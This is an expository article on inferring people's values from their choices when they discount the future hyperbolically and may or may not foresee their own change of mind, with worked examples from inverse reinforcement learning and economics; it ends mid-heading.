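# Inferring preferences from people who plan badly for their future selves

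## How values are inferred from choices, and what is assumed about later choices

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all practise preference inference, which means working out what people value from what they do. Kang (2026) gives three examples in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. A labour economist studies workers' choices between job offers to infer what they want from a job. A health economist studies physicians' treatment decisions to infer how they weigh risk against benefit. An engineer records skilled drivers so that a machine can pursue the same goals. Kang points out that in each case the records contain choices but not the values behind them. The person or agent who makes the choices is the *demonstrator*, and the researcher or algorithm that infers the values is the *analyst*.

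Values are worth inferring because they carry over to circumstances for which no record exists. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom changed the rate much, so past sales reveal little about what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a team of economists estimated what Danish motorists want from a car and then simulated their choices under other taxes. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

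An analyst infers values from choices using a *behavioural model*, a rule that specifies how values lead to choices. The analyst applies the rule in reverse, reasoning from the observed choices to the values behind them. When one choice leads to another, the rule must also cover what the demonstrator expects to do later. Nearly all the standard methods assume that the demonstrator expects to make the best possible choices later.

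### Decisions in sequence

The usual mathematical model of linked decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, which describe the situation; the actions available in each state; the probability of each next state after the demonstrator acts; and a *reward function* r(s, a), the value the demonstrator places on action a in state s. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. The next state is uncertain because shots go astray, and every stroke has a reward of −1. A *policy* specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

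A shot onto the green and a shot into a bunker both cost one stroke. The difference between them lies in the strokes still to come. The value of an action therefore has two parts:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the value of continuing from there, and E is the average over the possible next states. In the standard treatment, V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′, so the same formula applies at each later step. This recursion is called the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

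If the sequence has a last step, a planner can solve it by *backward induction*, which means finding the best action at the last step, treating its value as settled, then moving back one step and repeating. Suppose a student decides in the morning whether to stay at home, which is worth 5, or travel to the library. The trip itself is worth −1. At the library in the afternoon, the student will choose between working on a thesis, worth 8, and watching videos, worth 2. Backward induction starts with the afternoon. The thesis is worth more than the videos, so being at the library is worth 8, and going there is worth −1 + 8 = 7. That is more than the 5 from staying at home, so the student goes.

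Suppose the student has the same rewards but expects to end up watching videos. The library is then worth −1 + 2 = 1, and the student stays at home. The student's values are the same as before, but their forecast of the afternoon is different. The part of a behavioural model that supplies this forecast is the *future-self model*. In backward induction, it assumes that the later self will take the best action. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) makes the dependence explicit by defining an action's expected value in terms of what the agent assumes about its later choices.

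### Delay, and preferences that reverse

So far a reward has counted the same whenever it arrives. People commonly give later rewards less weight, and economists have mostly described this with *exponential discounting*, which multiplies a reward at delay t by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. (In the formula for Q, the second term is then multiplied by γ.) *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the model to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson, who called it completely arbitrary to suppose that people behave this way. Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple.

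An exponential discounter with a daily discount factor γ, choosing between $100 on day t and $110 the day after, compares 100γ^t with 110γ^(t+1). The factor γ^t cancels, so the choice is the same whether the $100 is due now or in 30 days. The discounter waits for the larger sum if γ is above about 0.91 and otherwise takes the smaller. A preference formed a month ahead therefore still holds when the day comes. This property, called time consistency, also requires that γ stay the same from one day to the next.

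*Hyperbolic discounting* gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply value falls. For example, a planner with k = 1 per day might choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. The $100 has a present value of 100/31, or $3.23, and the $110 has one of 110/32, or $3.44, so the planner prefers to wait for the $110. After 30 days, the $100 is worth its full amount and the $110 is worth only 110/2, or $55, so the planner takes the $100. The two payments are worth the same when the $100 is nine days away, and after that the planner prefers the $100. Any k above 0.1 per day produces such a reversal, because the hyperbola is steep close to the present and nearly flat far from it.

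There is extensive evidence that discount rates decline with delay, though it doesn't fit the formula neatly. In an experiment by Richard Thaler, which Frederick and colleagues report, the median subject wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 at once, which implies yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. Experimenters have also found reversals like the one between $100 and $110 in humans and in pigeons. But as Frederick and colleagues note, those studies compare near and distant choices made at the same time. To conclude that someone who prefers $110 at a distance would switch 30 days later, we must assume that the person discounts the same way on day 30 as on day 0. Daniel Read (2001) also found that people discount more in total when an interval is divided into parts. This could produce much of the apparent decline without hyperbolic discounting,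 and his subjects' rates were about equal over three successive eight-month periods.

A discount function specifies how much a delayed reward counts today, but not whether the planner foresees that it will change its mind. A naive planner does not foresee the change, while a sophisticated planner does and plans around it.

### Choices with noise in them

A behavioural model in which the demonstrator always takes the action of highest value gives every slip a probability of zero. One slip would then rule out the true reward function. Most analysts avoid this with *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an action grows with its value:

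P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in s. At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as α grows the demonstrator comes closer to always taking the best action. The probabilities depend only on the differences in value between actions. For the student who expects to work on the thesis, the library is worth 2 more than home, so the student goes to the library 55 percent of the time with α = 0.1, 88 percent with α = 1, and 99.8 percent with α = 3.

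Softmax choice makes serious errors rarer than minor ones, which is a reasonable account of carelessness but a worse account of errors that have a pattern. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a system that infers people's goals from accounts in ordinary language. It uses the softmax rule, a common choice in the field, and acknowledges that the rule covers only unsystematic departures from the optimum. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats these lapses as noise may predict the smoking very well and still misjudge what the person values, because repeatedly failing to choose an option looks like not wanting it.

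### Running the planner backwards

A planner takes a reward function and produces choices. An analyst who has the choices can try out reward functions and ask how probable each makes the record. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a judgement:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The result on the left is the *posterior*. The middle term is the *likelihood*, which comes from the behavioural model, and the last term is the *prior*, how plausible the analyst found each reward function before seeing the choices. Ramachandran and Amir set out this procedure for Markov decision processes in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They argued for a probability distribution over rewards because choices rarely single out one reward function. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of three states, and a high reward at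 any of the three would explain its policy. Their likelihood for an action is proportional to exp(α Q\*), where Q\* is the value of the action assuming every later choice is optimal.

People seem to reason in a similar way about one another. Baker and colleagues had 16 participants watch a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and rate how likely each goal was. The dot went around a wall that had goal B on its far side. When the wall was solid, this path was compatible with heading for B. When the wall had a gap that offered a shorter way to B, participants rated B much lower, evidently because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. A model that inverted a softmax planner and allowed the goal to change along the way predicted the ratings closely. The inference depends on how the dot would have continued as well as on the step it took, because going around the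 wall counts against B only if an agent heading for B would have continued efficiently after passing through the gap.

In the student example, an analyst knows that home is worth 5 to the student, the journey −1 and the videos 2. The analyst does not know whether the thesis is worth 8 or 4, and gives each possibility a prior probability of one half. The analyst assumes that α = 1 and that the student will choose optimally in the afternoon. In the morning, the student stays at home.

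If the thesis is worth 8, the library is worth 7, and the probability of staying at home is e^5/(e^5 + e^7), or 0.12. If the thesis is worth 4, which is still more than the videos are worth, the library is worth 3, and the probability of staying at home is e^5/(e^5 + e^3), or 0.88. Because the priors are equal, the posterior is proportional to the likelihoods, and the analyst is now 88 percent confident that the thesis is worth 4. With α = 0.5, the analyst would be 73 percent confident after the same morning, since a noisier student's choices are weaker evidence. Repeated observations can make up for this noise. At α = 1, each morning at home multiplies the odds in favour of the lower value by 7.4, so after three such mornings the odds are about 400 to 1.

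### Two literatures with one assumption

Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning is the forward problem of finding a good policy for a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the inverse task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Cognitive scientists call it *inverse planning*. The corresponding models in econometrics, called *dynamic discrete choice* models, are older and have roots in work by John Rust and others in the 1980s.

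The econometric models explain noise differently. Their demonstrator always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random component, called a shock, that the demonstrator sees and the analyst does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities, the analyst sees choices that follow the softmax rule exactly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a prominent family of machine-learning methods, reaches the same rule by giving the demonstrator a bonus for spreading out its choices. Kang proves that when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and the bonus has a matching size, the same reward function and discount factor lead to the same policy and the same distribution of records under both accounts. An analyst therefore could not determine which account is true from any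 number of such records.

The remaining difference between the two fields is mostly one of purpose. According to Rawat and Rust, economists want to forecast behaviour under new policies, while computer scientists want a reward for training a machine. Both fields value an action on the assumption that later choices will be optimal. In dynamic discrete choice, the demonstrator expects to see tomorrow's shocks and then choose optimally, which leads to a softened form of the Bellman equation. Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator may make a mistake today, but the value of each action assumes that it will make none afterwards. Rawat and Rust doubt that people optimise this well, since a program such as AlphaZero can beat any human at chess, and they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents who optimise imperfectly.

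The student's case shows how much the inference depends on what the analyst assumes about later choices. Videos are enjoyable at once and the benefits of a thesis come months later, so a hyperbolic discounter could well prefer the thesis in the morning and the videos in the afternoon. Suppose the student has spent many afternoons on videos and expects to do so again. Going to the library is then worth 1 whether the thesis is worth 8 or 4, and the probability of staying at home is 0.98 in both cases. Staying at home therefore carries no information about the thesis, however many mornings the analyst observes, and the correct posterior is still one half. The analyst who assumed an optimal afternoon choice has the same record but is 88 percent sure that the thesis matters little.

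## Planners who do or do not foresee their own change of mind

In the morning a person may prefer to work on a thesis, and by the afternoon prefer to watch videos, without having learned anything or acquired a new taste in between. Strotz (1955) argues in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that people who choose the best plan today will generally not follow it tomorrow if they are free to reconsider, even when everything has turned out as they expected. What they do before their preferences change depends on whether they foresee the change.

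### Why only exponential discounters always keep their plans

Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving a future date a special weight. Someone may care more about champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, or care less about it because it is months away. Only the weight based on delay changes as the date approaches, and this change leads people to abandon their plans.

Only exponential discounting rules out preference reversals for every choice between two rewards. Let D(t) be the weight on a reward at delay t, and suppose a planner can have x at delay t or a larger reward y one step later. The planner waits if D(t+1)/D(t) is greater than x/y. When it considers the same two rewards n steps earlier, it compares x/y with D(t+n+1)/D(t+n) instead. If the two ratios of weights differ, some value of x/y lies between them, and a planner who faces that choice will change its mind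 as time passes. Reversals are therefore impossible only if the ratio is the same at every delay. This makes the discounting exponential, with D(t) = γ^t, where γ is the constant ratio.

For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Because the ratios rise with delay, the planner intends to wait for the $110 when the choice is a month away, but takes the $100 when the day comes.

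Economists often prefer a simpler function, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward delayed by t ≥ 1 periods a weight of βδ^t. δ is an ordinary discount factor, and a β below 1 represents *present bias*. The first period of delay multiplies a reward's weight by βδ and each later period multiplies it by δ, so preferences reverse only when one of the rewards becomes immediate.

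Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a more general result that also allows the weights to change with the planner's age. A planner keeps its plans in every possible environment if and only if the weights it uses later are proportional to the ones it used at the start. When weights depend on delay alone, only exponential discounting meets this condition. Weights tied to the calendar can meet it in other ways, such as when a planner counts every reward before a fixed date in full and ignores everything afterwards.

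A planner that counts only the rewards at the present step and the next is inconsistent, because its horizon moves with it. Lattimore and Hutter put such a planner in an environment where stopping at step 1 earns a reward of 1/2, stopping at step 2 earns 2/3, stopping at step 3 earns 3/4, and so on. At each step the planner prefers to stop at the next one, so it never stops, and it receives no reward.

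These results concern what can happen in some environment. A hyperbolic discounter that never faces a choice that would reverse its preferences will carry out every plan. Lattimore and Hutter also show that the loss from changing plans, measured by the planner's original weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from step to step. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter are therefore harmless. But small changes can add up over many steps, and they construct an environment in which the loss comes close to this limit.

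### Resolute, naive and sophisticated planners

When preferences change over time, "the best policy" has more than one meaning. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) define three kinds of policy that could each be called best.

- A *resolute* policy is best by the weights that applied at the start. After n steps the planner still gives the current reward the weight D(n), the next one D(n+1), and so on.
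- A *naive* policy starts the weights afresh in every state. The planner works out the plan that is now best and takes its first action, on the assumption that it will carry out the rest.
- A *sophisticated* policy also starts the weights afresh, but each action must be the best one given that the same policy will choose all the later actions.

In their gym example, the planner first either buys a membership, with a reward of −1, or goes home, with a reward of 0. A planner with a membership can then exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home. One step after exercising, it receives benefits worth 30. It discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so it weights rewards now, one step away and two steps away by 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

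At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going home is worth 0, and buying a membership without using it is worth −1, so buying and exercising is the best plan. Once the planner has the membership, the −16 for exercising is immediate and the benefit of 30 is one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is worth 0.

| Planner | What it expects to do with a membership | First choice | What it does with a membership |
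|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Exercise | Buys | Exercises |
| Naive | Exercise | Buys | Goes home |
| Sophisticated | Go home | Goes home | Would go home |

The resolute planner exercises because it still applies the weights 1/2 and 1/3, which make exercising worth −8 + 10 = 2. The sophisticated planner correctly expects that it would waste a membership, so it doesn't buy one. All three planners have the same reward function and the same discount function, so an analyst would have to know or infer the type of planner to recover the rewards from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that with exponential discounting all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

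Resoluteness needs more explanation than naivety or sophistication, because a resolute planner acts against what it now prefers. Strotz thought that people often manage this by *precommitment*, which means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. His examples were insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months, although he could have earned interest on the money. In the gym example, a sophisticated planner would pay up to 1 at the start for a device that forced it to exercise. A naive planner would pay nothing, because it already expects to exercise. Strotz believed that precommitment is not more common because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and want to keep their options open.

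Sophisticated planners who cannot precommit can still follow what Strotz called the strategy of consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each favouring himself. Later economists formalised this comparison by treating each period's self as a separate player in a game.

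### Where the forecast enters the calculation

Evans and colleagues express both kinds of planner in one recursion, which differs from the usual one by an extra index d for delay. In the notation used so far, the value of action a in state s, when the planner considers it from d steps away, is:

Q_d(s, a) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[Q_{d+1}(s′, a′)]

The first term is the reward, discounted for its delay. The second is the value of whatever follows, one step further away. The average runs over the next state s′ and the next action a′, and the planner needs a forecast of a′. A softmax rule supplies it:

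P_d(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q_d(s, a))

The naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict their later actions. The naive planner draws the imagined action a′ from P_{d+1}, as if the later self would judge the options from the present distance. The sophisticated planner draws a′ from P_0, because the later self will judge the options at the moment of choice. For both planners, d is 0 when they act, so only the sophisticated planner's forecast is correct.

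The sophisticated planner predicts its later choice using delay 0 but values the consequences at delay d + 1. In the gym example, suppose α is so large that noise is negligible. The naive planner compares exercising with going home at delay 1 and finds values of 2 and 0. It expects to exercise and values the purchase at −1 + 2 = 1. The sophisticated planner makes the comparison at delay 0 and finds values of −1 and 0. It expects to go home and values the purchase at −1 + 0 = −1.

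With more noise, the two planners differ only in degree. At α = 1, the naive planner expects to exercise with probability 0.88 and buys the membership 68 percent of the time. The sophisticated planner expects to exercise with probability 0.27 and buys it 39 percent of the time, because even that small chance of exercising has some value at the start. Once they have a membership, both exercise at the same rate, 27 percent, because neither has a later choice left to forecast. A record of final choices, however long, therefore gives no evidence about whether a planner has foresight.

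### Planners who foresee part of the change

People may know they will be tempted but underestimate how strongly. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) formally models this *partial naivety*. The planner has a present bias of β but believes its later selves will have a bias of β̂. A sophisticated planner has β̂ = β, a fully naive one has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive one has β < β̂ < 1. The partially naive planner is certain of its mistaken belief, expects its later selves to share it, and doesn't fully learn the truth from experience. Its expectations are otherwise coherent. It predicts that each later self will take the best action for a self with bias β̂, and it doesn't change its prediction for a given date as that date approaches.

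Suppose the gym planner discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × (30 − 16) = 6, but once the planner has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1. A later self with bias β̂ would exercise only if 30β̂ > 16, or β̂ > 0.53 approximately. The planner's behaviour therefore depends only on whether it believes its later bias will be above or below this threshold. A planner who expects a bias of 0.52 does not buy a membership, as a sophisticated planner would not, while one who expects 0.55 buys a membership and wastes it, as a fully naive planner would.

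O'Donoghue and Rabin find the same kind of threshold for procrastination. In any given environment, a planner procrastinates severely only if they are naive enough, but any degree of naivety, however slight, is enough in some environments. They conclude that economists could go wrong by assuming complete sophistication, even if people are mostly sophisticated.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that a naive planner may never do a worthwhile task once a better one becomes available. Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and a task has a payoff of −2 on the day it is done and 5 on every later day. Doing it today is worth 20.5 to the planner and doing it tomorrow about 19.4, so the planner does it today. Suppose a second task is also available, with a payoff of −30 on the day it is done and 10 on every later day. Doing the second task today is worth 15, but doing it tomorrow is worth 27, which is more than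 either task is worth today. A naive planner therefore waits, faces the same values the next day, and never does either task. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that someone might join a company pension plan at once if it offered a single investment, but put it off indefinitely if it offered a menu, always intending to work out the best choice soon.

### When such policies exist, and when there are several

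A behavioural model is only useful for inference if it assigns definite probabilities to choices. Skalse and Abate prove that deterministic resolute, naive and sophisticated policies exist in every task that must end within a fixed number of steps. Naive and sophisticated planners need to know only their current state, but a resolute planner may also need to know how much time has passed. Suppose a resolute planner must choose between a reward of 2 now and 3 one step later, with k = 1. If its task began in this state, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If the task began two steps earlier, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3.

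Tasks with no fixed limit on their length are harder for sophisticated planners. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a planner at a fork can take a reward of 1 or a road to a reward of 100. If it takes the small reward, it returns to the fork two steps later with probability 0.99, and otherwise the task ends. The road takes 29 steps, so its reward is worth 100/30, or about 3.33, to the planner at the fork. If its later selves will always take the small reward, doing the same now is worth about 3.01 in total, so the planner prefers the road. If its next self will take the road, taking one small reward first is worth about 4.1 in total, so the planner prefers to do that. Therefore, no policy that always makes the same choice at the fork is sophisticated.

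Skalse and Abate conclude that a sophisticated planner must randomise here, which is true if the planner responds only to its current state. A planner that counts its visits can avoid randomising by taking the road on every 34th visit, because the alternative then is a long run of small rewards worth slightly less than 3.33. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that non-random sophisticated policies exist in a broad class of environments with no last step, if the policy can depend on the past.

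There may also be more than one sophisticated policy, and their values may differ. Skalse and Abate show this with a planner who can take a reward of 1/2 now or move on to a second choice, between 1 at once and 2 a step later. With k = 1, the later self values both options at 1 and is indifferent between them, but the earlier self, one step further back, values them at 1/2 and 2/3. Moving on is therefore worth 2/3 if the later self waits and 1/2 if it doesn't, and the later self makes no mistake either way. An exponential discounter never has this problem, because whenever its later self is indifferent, its earlier self is too.

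The simplest remedy is a rule for breaking ties. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), assume that an indifferent person does the task at once, and note that nobody is exactly indifferent when values are generic. Skalse and Abate have the planner choose among tied actions with equal probability, and prove that this gives a single set of values in any task of limited length. In the example, moving on is then worth 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3.

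Random shocks to taste, like those in dynamic discrete choice models, make a special rule for ties unnecessary. If the shocks have a continuous distribution, the probability that two actions have exactly equal value is zero, so each action at the last step has a unique probability of being the best. The self one step earlier can then assign a single value to each of its own actions, which makes its choice probabilities unique too. The same argument applies at every earlier step. Evans and colleagues' softmax planner also has unique choice probabilities over a finite horizon, because softmax assigns a definite probability to every action, tied or not.

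The argument works only if there is a last step to start from. Lattimore and Hutter's planner that counts only two steps, and can stop for 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, has no last step. If it is sophisticated, it has two possible policies, one in which it would stop at any odd-numbered step and one in which it would stop at any even-numbered step. Each self stops if it expects the next self to continue, and continues if it expects the next self to stop. The first policy yields 1/2 and the second 2/3. No self is indifferent under either policy, so a tie-breaking rule cannot decide between them. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as a further reason to avoid inconsistent discount functions when designing an agent, but an analyst who studies people cannot choose their discount functions.

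### What foresight gains and loses

O'Donoghue and Rabin give two examples, one in which foresight helps and one in which it hurts. On four successive Saturdays, a cinema shows a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and the best one, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. In the first example, a person must write a report on one of the Saturdays and miss that day's film. In the second, the person has a coupon for only one of the films. The present-biased planners have β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

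| Planner | Film missed to write the report | Film seen with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Mediocre (3) | Best (13) |
| Naive | Best (13) | Great (8) |
| Sophisticated | Good (5) | Mediocre (3) |

The naive planner puts off the report each week because missing a better film next week counts only half as much. The sophisticated planner knows that it would put off the report on the third Saturday and miss the best film. On the second Saturday it therefore compares a loss of 5 now with half of 13, and writes the report. With the coupon, the same foresight leaves it worse off. It knows that it would use the coupon on the third Saturday to see the great film, so on the second it would compare 5 with half of 8 and use the coupon then. On the first Saturday it therefore compares 3 with half of 5, and uses the coupon at once.

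In both examples the sophisticated planner acts sooner than the naive one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that it never acts later in any one-off task of this kind. It can even act sooner than someone with no present bias. In their third example, a person must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on either other day, and the sport missed is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Someone without present bias writes the paper on Saturday. A sophisticated planner with β = 0.5 knows that on Saturday it would put the paper off until Sunday, so it writes the paper on Friday and looks unusually diligent because of its present bias.

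In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) extend the comparison to any task with finitely many steps. They represent a task as a network of one-way links from a start to a goal, each with a cost, and set δ = 1. A planner with present bias multiplies the cost of the next link by b = 1/β, so at β = 0.5 it counts that cost double.

Suppose a job costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and both planners multiply the present day's cost by a bias factor b, here 2. On Thursday the naive planner compares 2 with 1.5 and waits, expecting to do the job on Friday. On Friday it compares 3 with 2.25 and waits again. The sophisticated planner foresees that it would wait on Friday, so on Thursday it compares 2 with Saturday's 2.25 and does the job at once. If the cost keeps growing by half each day, the naive planner's final cost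 grows exponentially with the number of days available. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the naive planner's cost can be exponentially higher than that of the best path, while the sophisticated planner's cost is never more than b times that of the best path.

The proof of the second limit works backwards from the goal. Let C(u) be what the sophisticated planner will actually pay from point u, let C\*(u) be the cost of the cheapest path, and let v be the next point on that path, reached by a link of cost c. Suppose the limit already holds at v. The planner could move to v, and whatever it does instead must seem at least as cheap to it. Since its perceived cost is never less than its actual cost:

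C(u) ≤ bc + C(v) ≤ bc + bC\*(v) = bC\*(u)

The naive planner has no such guarantee because it plans with C\*(v), the minimum cost of continuing, instead of C(v), the cost it will actually incur.

These are limits on the worst case, and in a particular task the naive planner may do better. In an example that follows Kleinberg and colleagues' construction, with b = 2, one route costs 10 now and then either 1 at the next step or 1.9 at the step after that. Another route costs nothing now and 21.8 later. The naive planner values the first route at 20 + 1 = 21 and takes it. At the next step it counts the immediate cost of 1 as 2, so it delays, and its total cost is 11.9. The sophisticated planner foresees the delay, values the first route at 21.9 and chooses the second. Its total cost is 21.8, which is 9.9 more than the naive planner's, although the delay it avoided would have added only 0.9.

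The general comparison reverses when the planner collects rewards instead of incurring costs. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a naive planner always obtains at least a fraction β of the best possible total, whereas a sophisticated one may obtain an exponentially small fraction, through the same kind of unravelling as with the coupon. They also show that, with costs, a planner who underestimates its bias can do as badly as a fully naive one, while a planner who overestimates it, with β̂ below β, incurs at most 1/β̂ times the lowest possible cost.

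A sophisticated planner's choices can also change in unexpected directions when its bias or reward changes. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' networks, a sophisticated planner with no present bias takes the same path as one with β = 0.1, but one with β = 0.5 takes a different path. By contrast, the values of β that lead a naive planner to take a given path always form an unbroken range.

In another network, a sophisticated planner with β = 0.5 accepts a task for a reward of 9, refuses it for 10 and accepts it again for 11. The first stage has a cost of 3. The planner can then finish immediately at a cost of 3, or wait a step and finish at a cost of 5. Immediate costs feel twice as large to this planner. At a reward of 9, it knows it would not finish after waiting, because the cost of 5 would then feel like 10. It therefore expects to finish without waiting, perceives a total cost of 6 +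 3 = 9 at the start, and accepts. At a reward of 10, it knows it would finish after waiting, so it would choose to wait. This raises the perceived cost at the start to 6 + 5 = 11, and the planner refuses. It values the extra reward, but refuses the task because the higher reward would lead its later self to wait.

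## Inferring preferences and foresight together

Someone who buys a gym membership and never uses it may be a naive planner who values exercise or a careless one who doesn't. Evans and colleagues infer both the type of planner and the person's values from the same actions, rather than assuming the type in advance.

### A demonstrator as a combination of unknowns

Evans and colleagues describe a demonstrator by five components:

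- U, the utility of each outcome, which serves as the reward function
- p, the demonstrator's beliefs, such as how likely it is that a shop is open
- Y, the type of planner: non-discounting, naive or sophisticated
- k, the hyperbolic discount rate
- α, the softmax precision

Once all five components have values, the recursion behind the planners gives a probability for every action in every state. The likelihood of a record is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each calculated at delay 0. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over the five components.

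Evans and colleagues give each component a uniform prior over a bounded continuous range, replace each range with a grid of values, and calculate the likelihood of every combination. To find the probability that someone prefers one restaurant to another, they add up the posterior probabilities of all the combinations in which that is true. They wrote the planners as short programs in WebPPL, a programming language with built-in inference methods, so adding a new bias means changing the planner's program but not the inference algorithm.

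The number of combinations grows quickly because it is the product of the number of grid values for each parameter. One example in the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues, 2019) uses eight possible rewards, five noise levels and five discount rates, which makes 200 possible demonstrators for a problem with a single unknown reward.

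The analyst must also decide which biases to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a paper and still misses the deadline. If the analyst treats the error as noise, they can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take lets the analyst choose between these explanations.

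### A donut shop on the way to a cafe

Evans and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one episode, Alice takes the shortest path towards the cafe, comes close to a donut shop on the way, and eats there. She could have gone to the other branch, which was nearer, if she had wanted donuts from the start, and she would have walked on if she had wanted the cafe throughout.

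A simplified version shows what the analyst can learn from this. Suppose the cafe is eight steps from Alice's starting point. The road to it forks after five steps, where one donut shop is one step away and the cafe is three steps away. The other donut shop is five steps from the start, in a different direction. Donuts are worth 4 to Alice, the cafe is worth V, and k = 1.

At the start, the discounted value is 4/6 for the nearer donut shop and V/9 for the cafe, so Alice sets out for the cafe only if V is above 6. At the fork, the discounted values are 4/2 for the donuts and V/4 for the cafe, so she turns off for the donuts only if V is below 8. If Alice is naive and makes few random errors, V must therefore be between 6 and 8. This range depends on the discount rate k. It runs from about 6.2 to 9.3 when k = 2, and no value of V satisfies both conditions when k is 1/7 or less.

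To see how enumeration combines these possibilities, suppose the analyst knows that α = 20 and that any discounting has k = 1. The analyst considers three types of planner and three values for the cafe. If Alice's walk consists of two choices, one at the start and one at the fork, its likelihood in each case is:

| Planner | Cafe worth 5 | Cafe worth 7 | Cafe worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discounting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
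| Naive | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Sophisticated | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

With equal priors, the analyst divides each entry by the total, 1.28, to obtain its posterior probability. There is a 70 percent probability that Alice is naive and the cafe is worth 7 to her. Including the other types, there is an 80 percent probability that the cafe is worth 7. A sophisticated planner is less likely to take this walk because it would foresee eating donuts and usually go to the nearer branch. A non-discounting planner would almost never make such a mistake at this noise level, but with α = 1 and a cafe worth 5, it would take the same walk 18 percent of the time. Evans and colleagues' full model leads to the same two explanations, that Alice is naive or that her choices are very noisy.

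Their model also divides each restaurant's utility into an *immediate* part, which arrives with the meal, and a *delayed* part, which arrives one step later. An option can therefore be tempting up close without being worth much overall. Suppose donuts give 10 at once and −6 a step later, a total of 4, while the cafe gives nothing at once and W a step later. Five steps away, the donuts have a discounted value of 10/6 − 6/7, or 0.81. One step away, their value is 10/2 − 6/3, or 3. Alice would now set out for the cafe if W were above 8.1, but turn aside for the donuts if W were below 15. She might give in to the donuts even if the cafe were worth more than three times as much to her.

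In another episode Beth, a sophisticated planner with similar preferences, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. In the version with a single utility for each restaurant, suppose her route takes ten steps. She prefers the cafe to the nearer donut shop if V/11 is greater than 4/6, so V must be above about 7.3. If V were above 8, she could take the short road without giving in. Her detour therefore implies that V is between about 7.3 and 8, an even narrower band than Alice's lapse implies, and it requires k to be above 0.6. In Evans and colleagues' posterior, too, the cafe's utility and the discount rate must balance. No discount rate explains the detour if the cafe is worth little, and if it is worth a great deal, Beth would need to discount steeply to be at risk of temptation.

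A false belief could also explain Beth's route. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and the analyst doesn't know whether she knew. She may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and gone on to the cafe. If she firmly believed it was open, her route is evidence that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her liking for noodles didn't affect her route, so the analyst learns nothing about it.

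### Comparing the inferences with people's

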